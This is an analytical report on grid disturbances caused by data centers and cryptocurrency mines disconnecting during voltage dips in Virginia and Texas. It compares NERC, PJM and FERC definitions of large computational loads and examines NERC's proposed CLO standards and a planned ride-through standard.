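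High voltage can also cause more load to disconnect, which raises the voltage further. If PJM is right about the second wave, the loss of the first 2,970 MW caused the loss of another 1,099 MW, or 37 MW for every 100 MW. A third wave did not follow, but a larger first loss in a network with fewer generators running nearby could start a longer chain. POWER Magazine describes a related problem when demand is low: some power plants are already running at their minimum and cannot reduce output. A load loss would thus be harder to manage on a mild spring night than on a July morning when PJM was serving 100 GW.

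### Texas: smaller losses on a smaller grid

In January 2026 NERC (2026) published a review of cryptocurrency mines in Texas that cut their load during normally cleared faults. A summary by Wharton (2026), in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews*, lists 26 such events, in which the load fell by 17% to 95%. The mines typically disconnected within milliseconds when voltage fell to about 0.7 p.u. They reconnected in stages, and the time this took varied enough that NERC wanted it tracked.

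A chart caption in RTO Insider's *NERC Report Discusses Crypto Ride-through in Texas* (2026) dates the events from January 2023 to September 2025. ERCOT's own list, which NERC (2026) included in a set of conference presentations, extends slightly later and includes four events that involved sites other than cryptocurrency mines. Three each involved a single industrial site with variable-speed motor drives, and one, in June 2025, involved oil and gas sites as well as mines. Three of these four events fall within the period of NERC's review, so some of the 26 events may not have been purely cryptocurrency events.

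The events at the Texas mines are trips rather than load transfers, because the machines stop. They are useful evidence because the same kind of voltage dip has caused the same kind of response more than two dozen times, at sites with no UPS to complicate the explanation. Virginia's record consists of a few very large events, which makes it hard to tell a pattern from bad luck. Some of the Texas trips look hard to prevent because, according to Wharton's summary, improvements at the mines are unlikely to help when a fault affects more than one phase.

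Most of these losses were probably far smaller than Virginia's, although Meier's tally also includes one Texas reduction of about 1,500 MW. But Texas can tolerate less lost load because ERCOT runs a separate, smaller synchronous grid. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* puts ERCOT's record demand at 85.5 GW. PJM, which is only one part of the Eastern Interconnection, was serving more than that on the morning of July 22.

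The formula from the first section shows the effect. Suppose the rotating machines in Texas hold 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy, a tenth of the figure used there for the East. A sudden loss of 3.87 GW would then raise frequency at

60 × 3.87 ÷ (2 × 200) = 0.58 Hz per second,

against 0.058 Hz per second in the East. At that rate it would pass 60.4 Hz in about seven-tenths of a second, before most governors could do much. Nor could the surplus spread to neighboring grids as PJM's did, because Texas connects to them only through a few direct-current links of limited capacity.

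ERCOT's studies have therefore found that it can safely lose at most about 2,600 MW of load at once, a limit meant to keep frequency below 60.4 Hz. The July 2026 loss would have exceeded that limit by nearly half. Patrick Gravois, an ERCOT engineer, wrote that ERCOT had already approved about 6,300 MW of large load to start drawing power, mostly cryptocurrency mines and traditional data centers. He also wrote that much of this load reduces consumption immediately during moderate voltage disturbances. The sites are spread out, so a single fault would not affect them all, but a fault that cut off about two-fifths of the load would reach the limit.

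### Did the events pose serious threats?

In November PJM (2026) wrote that the load transfers "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid", and in the same sentence that its control center had safely managed them. Its earlier statements were milder. In August it reported no significant reliability impacts from the July event, and in September it reported no "unresolvable" ones. In October, PJM's (2026) account of a FERC conference described the voltage fluctuations as "concerning". The measurements had not changed since August, but by October PJM was preparing to ask FERC for a rule.

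By those measurements, the July event was not a near miss. Frequency peaked less than a fifth of the way from 60 to 60.5 Hz, and PJM corrected its imbalance in nine of the 30 minutes it had. According to Ting, a company that sells electrical sensors, a senior PJM operations executive had publicly asked after the earlier events what would happen if the grid lost 3 GW or 5 GW. In July it lost 3.9 GW, and operators coped, on a summer morning with plenty of generation running.

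PJM's claim is more convincing as a statement about the trend. The largest loss grew about 2.6-fold in two years, and PJM expects computational load in its region to keep growing fast. Operators also had no warning of any of these events and could not control how much load left or when it returned. Dominion found that a data center fed power back into the fault three times during the reclosing attempts. When this happens, a line that the utility has disconnected may still be live, which is dangerous for anyone working near it. Ride-through rules alone would not necessarily prevent this.

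### Would PJM's rule have helped in July?

PJM's second claim is that its ride-through standards would have mitigated the effects of the July event if they had been "in place and adhered to". That is close to true by definition, because the fault was cleared normally, the standards call for load to stay connected through such faults, and load that stays connected causes no surplus. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, made the same point in August, saying that the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid" for a fault of this kind.

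It is less clear how much the rule would have helped, and PJM's announcement gives no estimate in megawatts. About 61% of the load that left the grid in July would have had to stay on it to reduce the loss to the 1,500 MW of 2024. Whether that was achievable depends partly on how far the voltage fell at each site. In 2024 it fell as low as 0.25 p.u. At that voltage, a UPS would need four times its normal current to keep its servers fully supplied from the grid. A rule can reasonably require such a site to return quickly, but probably not to keep drawing full power throughout the dip. The rule would also have to cover repeated dips and, if PJM's account of the second wave is correct, high voltage.

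Some of the load lost in 2024 may have been at sites below PJM's proposed threshold of 50 MW. Bauer's count of about 60 load points implies an average loss of only 25 MW at each. The sites may have been larger than that average suggests, since one site can have several load points and may drop only part of its load, but a substantial share of the load could still have been below the threshold.

Almost all the load that left the grid in July was at existing sites, which PJM would give a year to comply. The rule would have applied to them on July 22, 2026 only if it had taken effect by July 22, 2025, five months after the second Virginia event. PJM's September draft, *Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), also placed sites that had started a connection study before November 1, 2026 in a separate transition category.

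The interaction depended on the utility's settings as well as the data centers'. In its review of the 2024 event, published in January 2025, NERC advised utilities to consider voltage-sensitive load when they configure automatic reclosing. Eighteen months later, line 2031 still made three reclosing attempts from each end, at nearly the same intervals as the line that failed in 2024. If counters caused the first wave in July, fewer attempts or longer gaps between them might have kept much of that load on the grid without any new rule for data centers. However, Dominion would have restored service more slowly after ordinary temporary faults.

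## Which facilities count as large computational loads

NERC, PJM and FERC each set a 50 MW threshold for the sites they want to cover, but they measure it differently. They also differ in how they treat factories, expansions and data centers beside power plants.

### Three definitions

NERC's August draft, quoted in Brinckman (2026), *NERC Computational Load Standards*, defines a Computational Load Site as one or more buildings, structures or installations at a single location that "primarily contains information technology infrastructure" and takes its power through equipment connected to the Bulk-Power System. The infrastructure can serve software, artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency mining or other data center work. The definition has no minimum size, but NERC's registry criteria require a site's owner and operator to register if the site's total connected load is at least 50 MW and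 its supply comes through equipment connected at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more.

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, defines Large Computational Loads as "load facilities, including data centers and other computational facilities", that draw their power substantially through power electronics, such as the rectifiers in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS).

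FERC's "large load" category applies to transmission service in general, not just to ride-through. Under its June order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), a large load can belong to any industry. FERC said only that this definition appeared reasonable. The order prompted PJM's proposal, but PJM's category includes existing and co-located sites that FERC's leaves out.

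| | NERC, August draft | PJM, September draft | FERC, June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of load | Primarily information technology | Substantially supplied through power electronics | Any commercial or industrial |
| Size | 50 MW total connected load | 50 MW in aggregate | 50 MW peak load |
| Voltage | 100 kV or more | 100 kV or more | Above 69 kV |
| Existing sites | Included | Included | Excluded |
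| Load co-located with a power plant | Not excluded | Included | Excluded |

The voltage thresholds of "above 69 kV" and "100 kV or more" cover nearly the same sites, because the next common American transmission voltage after 69 kV is 115 kV.

The size tests could differ more. In ordinary engineering usage, connected load is the combined rating of a site's equipment, while peak load is the most the site draws at one time. If NERC uses "connected load" in this sense, a site with 60 MW of equipment that never draws more than 45 MW would meet NERC's test but not FERC's. PJM's draft does not specify what to add up.

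According to Walton, NERC's thresholds were still 50 MW and 100 kV at the final ballot in October. PJM announced its November filing with the same 50 MW threshold. The wording around these numbers may have changed between draft and filing, and some of the hard cases below depend on that wording.

### How one entity became two

NERC started with a much broader definition in its 2025 alert on large loads. As quoted in Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, it covered any commercial or industrial load that could endanger the grid because of its demand, its operating characteristics "or other factors". It had no megawatt threshold and was not limited to computing. A definition this broad works for advice to utilities, but a company facing mandatory standards has to be able to tell whether they apply to it.

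On April 1, 2026, NERC proposed numerical criteria and a single new category, the Computational Load Entity, meaning an end user that receives power for computational load or a company that hosts such users. The law firm Steptoe called the plan "a transformative shift" and estimated that, under FERC's penalty guidelines, a registered company would face a $17.5 million penalty if its violation caused an event like the one in July 2024.

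NERC took comments until May 15. In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file registry criteria along with the first standards. On August 19, NERC published a substantially different draft. The April column below follows the list in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026).

| | April draft | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Computational Load Entity | Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator |
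| Minimum total load | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Minimum voltage | 60 kV | 100 kV |
| Computing at the site | At least 1 MW | Site primarily contains information technology |
| Connection to the grid | A single point | One or more points |

NERC (2026) attributed the revision to comments on the April draft, but its August notice does not link particular comments to particular changes. The April draft had some evident problems. A 20 MW factory or university on a 69 kV line would have had to register because of a 1 MW server room. In a shared data center, the landlord and every tenant with 1 MW of servers seem to have met the criteria. The test applied at a single point of interconnection, so a site could have stayed under 20 MW by dividing its supply among several points.

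The August draft addresses all of these but leaves out smaller sites. Using NERC's alerts and a commercial data set, Brinckman estimates that the US has 41,827 MW of active data center load, with another 37,675 MW expected by the end of 2027. The August thresholds would cover 68,228 MW of the combined total, or 86%. A 75 MW threshold would cover 63,960 MW, or 80%. Texas already uses a 75 MW threshold in its large-load rules, which have no voltage test and do not distinguish computing from other industry.

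The estimates do not include the April thresholds, but those could have covered at most the full 79,502 MW. By raising them, NERC therefore excluded at most 11,274 MW, or 14% of the total. It probably excluded a larger share of companies, since five 20 MW sites have the same combined load as one 100 MW site.

The split between owner and operator follows NERC's existing practice of registering Generator Owners and Generator Operators separately for power plants. The Computational Load Owner "owns and maintains" a site and the Computational Load Operator "operates" it. One company can be both. The split lets NERC make the company that controls the hardware responsible for equipment and records, and the one with staff on duty responsible for communications. It also means that a company now has to work out what its site is before it can tell whether it must register, as Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational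 Load Registration* points out.

### Six hard cases

The drafts are fairly clear about expanding sites, data centers beside power plants, and campuses under one owner. They are much less clear about sites connected at distribution voltage, rented data centers, and factories with server halls. NERC would leave day-to-day registration to its Regional Entities, such as Texas RE, and its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) mentions an exception process, so some of these questions may be settled case by case.

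If one company owns four 40 MW buildings on one campus, NERC's draft treats them as a 160 MW site, because the definition of a site can include several buildings and the size test adds their load across all points of connection. If each building has a different owner, the result is less clear. A single building also fits the definition, so each owner could argue that it has a separate 40 MW site and need not register. The definition also includes the words "at a single location", which Meier omits from a summary of the same draft. Without them, the definition would not clearly prevent NERC from combining buildings miles apart.

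PJM's draft requires loads to "aggregate to" 50 MW but does not specify whether the total is for a building, a campus or everything one customer owns. FERC's definition applies to a customer at a single site, so it covers one customer with four buildings but apparently not four customers with one building each.

A 49 MW site is below PJM's threshold, but PJM's draft covers it once a modification takes it to 50 MW or more. The facility must then comply "as part of the modification", which seems to mean the whole facility and not only the added load. Under NERC's draft, the owner and operator would meet the registration test when total connected load reached 50 MW. FERC's definition covers only new customers, so on its face it would exclude an existing customer that grew from 49 to 500 MW.

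A data center beside a power plant is a co-located load if it connects on the plant's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. FERC left co-located loads out of its June order because it was already addressing them in a separate PJM proceeding. PJM's ride-through draft includes them, with voltage measured at the plant's connection point. NERC's draft does not exclude them if the site has any connection to the Bulk-Power System and meets the size and voltage tests.

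Including data centers supplied directly by a neighboring plant makes physical sense. If such a data center is drawing 300 MW from the plant and switches to its batteries, the plant's 300 MW flows onto the grid, creating the same surplus as if the data center were miles away. The plant has its own ride-through obligations, and the working group's request for a later NERC standard includes coordinating them with the data center's. A data center that is only near a plant, for example two substations away, can be what FERC calls an "electrically proximate large load", and it is still a large load under the June definition.

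A utility might serve a 60 MW data center at a distribution voltage of 34.5 kV from a substation that connects to a 230 kV line. PJM's draft covers only facilities connected to the transmission system at 100 kV or more, which on a plain reading excludes this site. If the data center's owner bought the transformer and took delivery at 230 kV, the draft would cover the same data center. Unless the filed text closes this gap, a site's duty to ride through a fault could depend on who owns its transformer.

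The test in NERC's draft depends on the voltage at which the equipment supplying the site connects. The data center doesn't have to own that equipment, so a utility's transformer could satisfy the test. The draft standards support this reading because, according to Meier's summary, they allow for a distribution company to own a site's main transformer. But if any upstream transformer counted, the voltage test would exclude almost no sites, since nearly all grid power passes through a transformer that would satisfy it. A site with a dedicated substation probably counts, but the draft is less clear about one that shares distribution lines with other customers.

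A landlord whose tenants control the servers is the natural Computational Load Owner if it owns and maintains the building and its power equipment. The operator is harder to identify because the landlord's staff may run the power and cooling while the tenants run the computers. The landlord is the better choice of operator for load transfers, since the UPS settings usually determine whether the site leaves the grid, but the tenant has more control over the power swings of AI training.

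The phrase "owns and maintains" is also unclear when a tenant leases a whole building and installs its own UPS, because neither the landlord nor the tenant clearly does both. Ampyx Cyber's *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions* advises companies to identify separately who owns the facility, who can order a reduction in load and who manages the AI workloads, because these may be different organizations. PJM's definition avoids the problem by describing a facility instead of a company. Its draft places the duty on the customer that takes transmission service to supply the facility. That customer may be a utility rather than the landlord or any tenant.

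A factory that draws 100 MW, including 30 MW for a server hall, would easily have met NERC's April criteria. The August draft covers only sites that "primarily" contain information technology, and does not specify whether to measure that by floor space, equipment or power. If the measure is power, the factory as a whole would not qualify, because servers use only 30% of its power, and the server hall draws too little to qualify on its own. If the factory drew 200 MW and the server hall 60 MW, the hall could qualify on its own, provided NERC accepted it as a separate site.

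MISO's more precise rule defines a computational load as a load above 50 MW that includes at least 25 MW of information technology (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). The 100 MW factory would count under this rule. Under PJM's draft, whether it counts depends on how much of its power passes through power electronics, including its motor drives, and the servers might make no difference. FERC's definition would cover the factory if it were a new customer, regardless of what it made.

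### Why computing and not other industry

FERC singled out computational loads because of their size and their sensitivity to changes in voltage and frequency, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July order. FERC also cited several disturbances in which these loads had caused or contributed to instability, the National Law Review reports. NERC had already narrowed its focus to computational loads in May, when it issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent type, on them alone. It had issued only two other Level 3 alerts in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law.

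Other industries can also be large and sensitive. ERCOT's list of sudden load losses includes industrial sites with variable-speed drives. Steptoe notes that concern about large loads has extended to hydrogen electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water.

The stronger argument for separate treatment is that clustered data centers react alike to a single disturbance, and that their owners lose little when the facilities disconnect from the grid. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* emphasizes the first problem. A factory that stops during a voltage dip loses production, so its owner already has a reason to prevent that. The argument is weaker for cryptocurrency mines, which also stop working when they disconnect, but their record in Texas is a reason to include them anyway.

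PJM defines these loads by their equipment, which is closer to the technical cause than NERC's definition by use. Two sites with the same rectifiers and settings affect the grid in the same way, whether they train an AI model or make hydrogen. But PJM's draft may cover more than its title suggests, because electrolyzers and aluminum smelters also draw their power through rectifiers, and the word "including" makes data centers only an example. PJM probably does not intend to regulate smelters as computational loads, and a few words in the tariff could exclude them. NERC's definition avoids this uncertainty but would leave a 200 MW electrolyzer unregistered even if it disconnected during every voltage dip.

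### Could many smaller sites cause the same event?

Sites below 50 MW can respond to the same voltage dip as large ones do, and some of the load lost in 2024 may have been at such sites. If 38 sites of 40 MW each disconnected completely, the grid would lose about 1,500 MW of load. It would take 97 such sites to match the July 2026 loss.

By Brinckman's figures, 14% of current and planned computational load nationwide falls outside NERC's thresholds. The two Virginia clusters involved in July have a combined maximum load of about 6,440 MW, so the same share there would be roughly 910 MW. Today's share may be higher, because planned sites tend to be large. If all 11,274 MW outside the thresholds nationwide is already operating, it makes up 27% of active load, which would be about 1,740 MW in the two clusters. Smaller sites there might therefore be able to cause an event like the one in 2024,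 but only if Virginia resembles the national average and nearly all of them disconnected at once. On these figures, they could not cause a 3.9 GW loss by themselves.

Facilities below the size threshold for registration in NERC's draft could still make a large event worse, because the total load in an area matters more than the size of any one site. In April comments on its own operating rules, ERCOT (2026) said there is a risk of cascading outages when more than 3,200 MW of large computational load in one area is prone to trip at low voltage. This is higher than ERCOT's 2,600 MW limit for a sudden loss, presumably because the limit includes a safety margin. Sixty-six sites of 49 MW would together exceed 3,200 MW, and none of their owners would have to register under NERC's draft.

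NERC's working group on large loads has made the opposite point, that several 100 MW loads may have less impact than one 500 MW load. This is true if the sites are far apart or have different settings, because some will stay connected when others disconnect. It is much less true for neighboring sites with similar UPS settings.

A lower threshold in areas where vulnerable sites cluster would address this directly, but neither NERC's nor PJM's draft includes one. According to Meier, the working group instead plans to request a standard under which planners would study what happens when clusters of computational loads disconnect and reconnect. Planners could then prepare for what smaller sites might do, and the owners of those sites would not have to change any settings.

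## What NERC proposes: studies, data, communications and recording

NERC's package would give data centers and cryptocurrency mines many of the duties that power plants already have. NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists three new standards (CLO-001-1, CLO-002-1 and CLO-003-1) and new versions of two existing ones (FAC-001-5 and FAC-002-5). Brinckman explains that the drafting team mostly took requirements that utilities and plant owners have followed for years and added the Computational Load Owner or Operator to them.

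The table follows Meier's summary of the August drafts. The text NERC filed in November is probably close to those drafts, because NERC's process allows only minor changes before a final ballot.

| Duty | Who has it | New standard | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write connection requirements | Owner of the grid equipment or power plant that the site connects to | CLO-001 | FAC-001 |
| Study new sites and qualified changes | Grid planners | CLO-001 | FAC-002 |
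| Supply model data | Computational Load Owner | CLO-001 | MOD-032 |
| Show that the model matches the equipment | Computational Load Owner | CLO-001 | MOD-026 |
| Supply operating data | Computational Load Owner and Operator | CLO-002 | TOP-003, IRO-010 |
| Follow operating instructions | Computational Load Owner | CLO-002 | TOP-001, IRO-001 |
| Keep voice contact and train staff | Computational Load Operator | CLO-002 | COM-001, COM-002 |
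| Set up a process for protection settings | Computational Load Owner | CLO-003 | PRC-027 |
| Record disturbances | Computational Load Owner, or whoever owns the main transformer | CLO-003 | PRC-028 |

### CLO-001: connection studies and model data

CLO-001 would apply before construction starts. Companies would have to write connection requirements specifically for computational loads that connect to their lines, substations or power plants. These would include procedures for coordinating studies and for reporting a new connection or a "qualified change" to an existing site. By July the drafting team had limited this duty to companies that have or expect such a site, according to *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (Wharton, 2026).

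Grid planners must then study each new site and each qualified change, and the owner must cooperate. A steady-state study checks line flows and voltages under ordinary conditions. A short-circuit study checks whether circuit breakers can interrupt the largest fault current. A dynamics study simulates the seconds after a disturbance, and it is the only one of the three that could predict a load transfer.

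The standard requires each planning coordinator, the body responsible for planning a region's grid, to define "qualified change" and publish its definition. The definition matters to the data center industry because owners replace their computing equipment every three to seven years. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, told NERC that changes should be judged where the site meets the grid, since new servers rarely alter a site's electrical behavior (*Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants*, 2026). That seems right for swapping one cloud server for another behind the same UPS. But if a site switches from cloud computing to AI training, the power swings of training can reach the grid, and a test at the grid connection would catch them only if it included limits on such swings.

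Planners also decide what data they need for their models, but owners must at least supply the settings and capabilities that govern tripping, ride-through and recovery, the amount or percentage of information technology at the site, and its expected use. The first item matters most for load transfers, because owners and vendors have often kept those settings confidential. Owners must update the data at least every 13 months, as well as after commissioning and any qualified change. These extra updates do not restart the 13-month period.

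The owner must also document that the model's adjustable settings match those of the equipment in service, which NERC calls model verification. This would catch an error such as a planner's model being set to switch a site to battery at 0.7 p.u. when the installed UPS switches at 0.8. It would not show whether a model with the right settings predicts the site's behavior. That takes validation, which compares the model's predictions with recordings of a real disturbance. For example, one Dominion site responded very differently to two similar dips, and a model of it could have the correct settings and still be wrong about one of them.

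FAC-001 and FAC-002 already cover the connection of "end-user facilities", which include data centers. NERC would remove Computational Load Sites from that category so that a single failure could not violate two standards, a risk Brinckman calls "double jeopardy". CLO-001 and the two revised standards share one implementation plan, presumably to prevent a gap between the old rules and the new.

A 30 MW data center can meet NERC's definition of a Computational Load Site, which has no minimum size, so the change would remove it from the FAC standards, along with larger sites. Planners would presumably study it under CLO-001 instead, but its owner would fall below the registration threshold and have no duty to supply data.

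### CLO-002: operating data, instructions and voice contact

Once a site is running, CLO-002 would govern its dealings with grid control rooms. Grid operators would have to specify the data they need to plan operations, monitor the system and assess its condition in real time, and the site's owner and operator would have to provide it. Because the standard does not list the data, a company with sites in PJM, MISO and ERCOT could face three different specifications. Uptime Institute points out that the drafts do not explain how the grid bodies should coordinate their requests.

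An operating instruction is an order from a control room, for example to cut consumption because a line is overloaded. Wharton reports that the drafting team extended NERC's definition of the term to cover computational load sites. Under TOP-001, one of the two standards behind this duty, a power plant need not follow an order if it physically cannot do so or if doing so would break the law or endanger people or equipment. If CLO-002 keeps the same exceptions, an owner could not refuse an order just because it would stop computing work.

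According to Meier's summary, the owner must obey the control room's orders and the operator must maintain voice contact. If these are different companies, the operator's employee would answer the control room's call, but the owner would be liable if the order were ignored. Their contract would have to address this split in responsibility.

Grid and site operators must each have a way to talk to the other and notice if it fails. Site operators must train their staff to handle spoken instructions. Under COM-002, the existing standard, the person who receives an order repeats it back, and the sender confirms it or issues it again. According to Uptime Institute, an earlier draft required a list of certified employees, with at least one on site during a grid event. Meier's August summary mentions only initial training, so the drafting team may have dropped the stricter rule.

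None of this can prevent a load transfer, because a voltage dip ends before anyone could make a call, but it could help afterward, when sites wait for staff to reconnect them, as in 2024. If sites had a working voice link and were required to follow instructions, control room operators could tell them when to reconnect and in what order.

### CLO-003: protection settings and recorders

CLO-003 would require three kinds of recorder. A sequence-of-events recorder logs when each circuit breaker opens or closes. A fault recorder captures voltage and current on all three phases in fine detail for a short time, and a dynamic disturbance recorder tracks slower changes over a longer period. The fault and disturbance recorders would go on the high-voltage side of the main transformer or at the common point of connection, and the company that owns the transformer would be responsible for them, even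 if it is a utility. If a recorder failed, the responsible company would have to restore it and submit a corrective action plan.

According to Uptime Institute, the drafts called for clocks accurate to within a millisecond and for data to remain retrievable for 20 days. The institute recommends keeping recordings of grid events for at least three years. Accurate clocks would have helped after the July 2026 event, when PJM's and Dominion's records differed by nearly a minute on the timing of the second wave of load loss. With synchronized recorders at each site, investigators could have seen whether the sites in that wave left the grid before or after the last two voltage dips.

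Investigators would learn less from the recorders about what happens inside a site. A UPS can switch to battery by shutting down its rectifier, without opening any breaker. Instruments at the main transformer would then record the load disappearing, but the breaker log might show nothing. Investigators would still need the UPS's own records to learn whether a dip counter or a low-voltage threshold triggered the switch.

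The rule on protection settings is similarly limited. Each owner must establish a process for developing new and revised settings, but an owner could follow a careful process and still keep a three-dip counter. The rule also may not cover that counter, because NERC's definition of a protection system centers on relays and the circuits that serve them and might not include UPS controls.

The recorder rules come from PRC-028, a standard for wind, solar and battery plants. Its companion, PRC-029, sets ride-through limits for those plants. NERC's first phase for data centers includes recorder rules but no equivalent ride-through limits.

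### When the duties would begin

Brinckman expects FERC to approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027. The implementation plan that Wharton presented in July appears to phase in most duties over six to 15 months, counted from the start of the quarter after approval. If so, those duties would begin between October 2027 and July 2028, which fits Meier's advice to Texas companies to prepare for implementation from 2027. Sites already in service would have longer to install recorders, with half due within three years and all by January 1, 2032. NERC may have changed these periods in the three plans it put to the vote.

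### A 200 MW data center from application to operation

Suppose a developer applies in late 2028 to connect a 200 MW data center to a 230-kilovolt line in PJM's territory. One company will own and operate the data center, and only NERC's standards apply. The developer starts with the transmission owner's connection requirements for computational loads. It then tells the planners that 160 MW will serve computers used for AI training and the rest will serve cooling and other equipment. It also has to disclose that the UPS stops drawing grid power when voltage falls below 0.7 p.u. and takes 14 to 25 seconds to return fully to grid power, which are the typical settings described earlier.

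The planners simulate a nearby fault that lowers voltage at the site to 0.6 p.u. for a tenth of a second. In the simulation, 160 MW of load disconnects from the grid. They can then plan for that loss, and if they know of nine similar sites nearby, they can see that one fault might disconnect 1,600 MW. But CLO-001 does not require the developer to choose a more tolerant UPS. The transmission owner could insist on one in its own connection requirements, as Dominion and AEP already do. Otherwise, the project can go ahead as designed.

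Construction ends in 2030. The contractor has set the UPS to switch at 0.75 p.u. instead of 0.7, so the owner must send a revised as-built model and documentation that the model's settings match the equipment. If the owner had made its regular update three months earlier, the next regular update would still be due ten months later.

In the first summer, a line overloads and the control room tells the site to reduce its demand to 120 MW. The site's operator repeats the order and carries it out. Some weeks later, with the site back at full load, lightning strikes a line and voltage at the site falls to 0.6 p.u. for a tenth of a second, as in the study. The computers switch to battery and the grid loses 160 MW of load for up to 25 seconds, even though the site has complied with every requirement. The recorders capture the event, the grid operator asks for the data within 20 days, and the planners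 find that their model was right.

Three years later the owner replaces the servers. If this counts as a qualified change under the planning coordinator's definition, the planners must study the site again before the new equipment goes into use. Otherwise the planners first learn of the change from a routine data update, which may come up to 13 months after the last one.

### From alert to filing

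NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024. In September 2025 it issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions to industry and asks for responses. According to a board resolution in NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026), the responses suggested that computational loads could grow exponentially within four years and that the risks called for immediate action. NERC reported in April that a separate white paper had found the existing standards "inadequate" for connecting such loads reliably.

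The Level 3 alert followed in May 2026 and set out seven "essential actions". Its title lists modeling, studies, instrumentation, commissioning, operations, protection and control. One action was to build general computer models of data centers for planners who lack a model of a particular site. Registered companies must report back to NERC on its alerts, but the recommended actions do not have the force of a Reliability Standard. The actions could also reach data centers only through utilities and grid operators, because data centers were not yet on NERC's registry. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes the alert and a voluntary guideline as a bridge to the mandatory standards.

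NERC's Standards Committee approved formal drafting on May 20, and by June 11 the drafting team was on its fourth version. While the team wrote the standards, NERC's registration staff worked out which companies would have to follow them.

FERC's order of July 16 made the end-of-year target compulsory but gave NERC wide discretion over the content. FERC asked for "near-term measures capable of reducing identified reliability risks" and allowed NERC to submit standards in phases. The order does not mention ride-through, whereas FERC's order to PJM a month earlier named the lack of ride-through requirements as a concern. Virginia had its largest load transfer six days after the July order.

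On August 13, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, wrote to the heads of power companies, citing the loss of more than 3 GW in PJM. He asked them to review their companies' positions personally and to stress "the urgency of passing these initiatives on first ballot", according to Ampyx Cyber, which quotes the letter. Companies had until September 3 to join the ballot pools, and voting ran from September 9 to 18.

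A NERC standard has traditionally needed a two-thirds majority to pass, weighted across ten industry segments, with at least three-quarters of the ballot pool taking part. Large electricity users make up one segment, and a company and its affiliates get one vote per segment, so data center owners could not have outvoted the utilities, generators and grid operators that want information from them.

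The drafts then moved faster than planned. The July timetable allowed for another round of comments in October or November and adoption by NERC's board in December. But Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, reported on October 15 that the standards had passed and were on their way to the board. That was 27 days after the first ballot ended, too soon for another comment period as long as the first, which lasted 30 days, so Robb probably got the first-ballot passage he asked for. The board must have adopted the standards between that report and the November filing, since NERC cannot submit a standard to FERC without the board's approval.

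### Why the first phase sets no ride-through limits

NERC's stated reason is that minimum limits need more technical work than it could finish in 2026. Its working group still had to decide whether the limits should be national, regional or local, and how to write requirements for recovery after a fault. Borrowed language, which Wharton called "time-tested", avoided much of that argument because few utilities could easily object to wording they had already accepted for their own equipment.

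Collecting information first also has practical advantages. A ride-through limit is hard to set well when planners do not know what existing equipment can tolerate, and hard to enforce without recordings of the site's voltage and power draw. CLO-001 and CLO-003 would supply both kinds of information. Grid operators could also use the new studies immediately, for example by keeping more generators ready to absorb reactive power near a cluster of sensitive sites.

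In the first phase, the drafting team expected connection requirements, studies and models to address part of the ride-through risk. A transmission owner that learns from a study that a proposed site would disconnect from the grid during a routine fault can write a limit into its own connection terms, but the standard does not require it to. This is a weakness because competition for data center projects gives some utilities a reason to be lenient, and a site in one utility's territory can cause problems in another's.

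The main objection is that a site could meet every requirement in the package and still disconnect as the Virginia sites did in July. With better models, PJM might have known beforehand that more than 3 GW could disconnect at once, and better recorders would have helped explain why it did, but neither would have kept the load connected.

Some in the industry think NERC could have gone further. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that firm rules already work in Texas, where the first facilities built to the state's new standard are about to come online. Cooper runs ON.energy, a supplier with a commercial interest in such rules, and there is no evidence yet of how these facilities behave in a real fault because they are not yet operating. Still, developers are evidently willing to build to a numerical limit. That weakens the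 argument that NERC had to wait for the technology to settle, though it does not show that NERC could have agreed on and passed a national limit by December.

On balance, the sequence is defensible if the second phase follows quickly. Much of the first phase's value comes from making a ride-through rule easier to write and enforce, and that value shrinks if the rule takes years.

### The draft request for a disturbance-performance standard

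NERC begins a new standard with a Standard Authorization Request, a document that sets out what a drafting team may write. Its Large Load Working Group prepared one in August for minimum performance during and after disturbances. The group was due to approve the draft on August 20 and send it on August 25 to NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee, which would decide whether to release it for public comment. According to Meier, NERC staff had told the group that FERC and NERC's board wanted the request as soon as possible.

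The request covers ride-through for voltage and frequency, and three related matters:

- **Post-fault active power recovery.** The standard would set how much of its earlier consumption a site must resume after voltage returns to normal, and how fast.
- **Rate of change of frequency.** Equipment would have to tolerate frequency that moves quickly, not only frequency that strays far from 60 Hz. This matters most in Texas, because its grid is much smaller.
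- **Current during a disturbance.** The extra current that a UPS draws during a dip pulls voltage down further. If a standard capped the current at its normal level, a 200 MW site could draw 140 MW during a dip to 0.7 p.u. and take the other 60 MW from its batteries.

The working group's draft white paper on the same subject made eight recommendations. It proposed a national voltage requirement, based on ERCOT's NOGRR282 rule "with modifications", and a separate frequency requirement for each synchronous grid. Texas RE also describes the Texas rule as the proposed baseline for future NERC-wide requirements. Treating voltage and frequency differently makes engineering sense. Data centers in Virginia and Texas use similar power supplies and experience similar voltage dips, so one voltage curve could serve both, but a frequency limit that suits the Eastern Interconnection might be too lenient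 for Texas.

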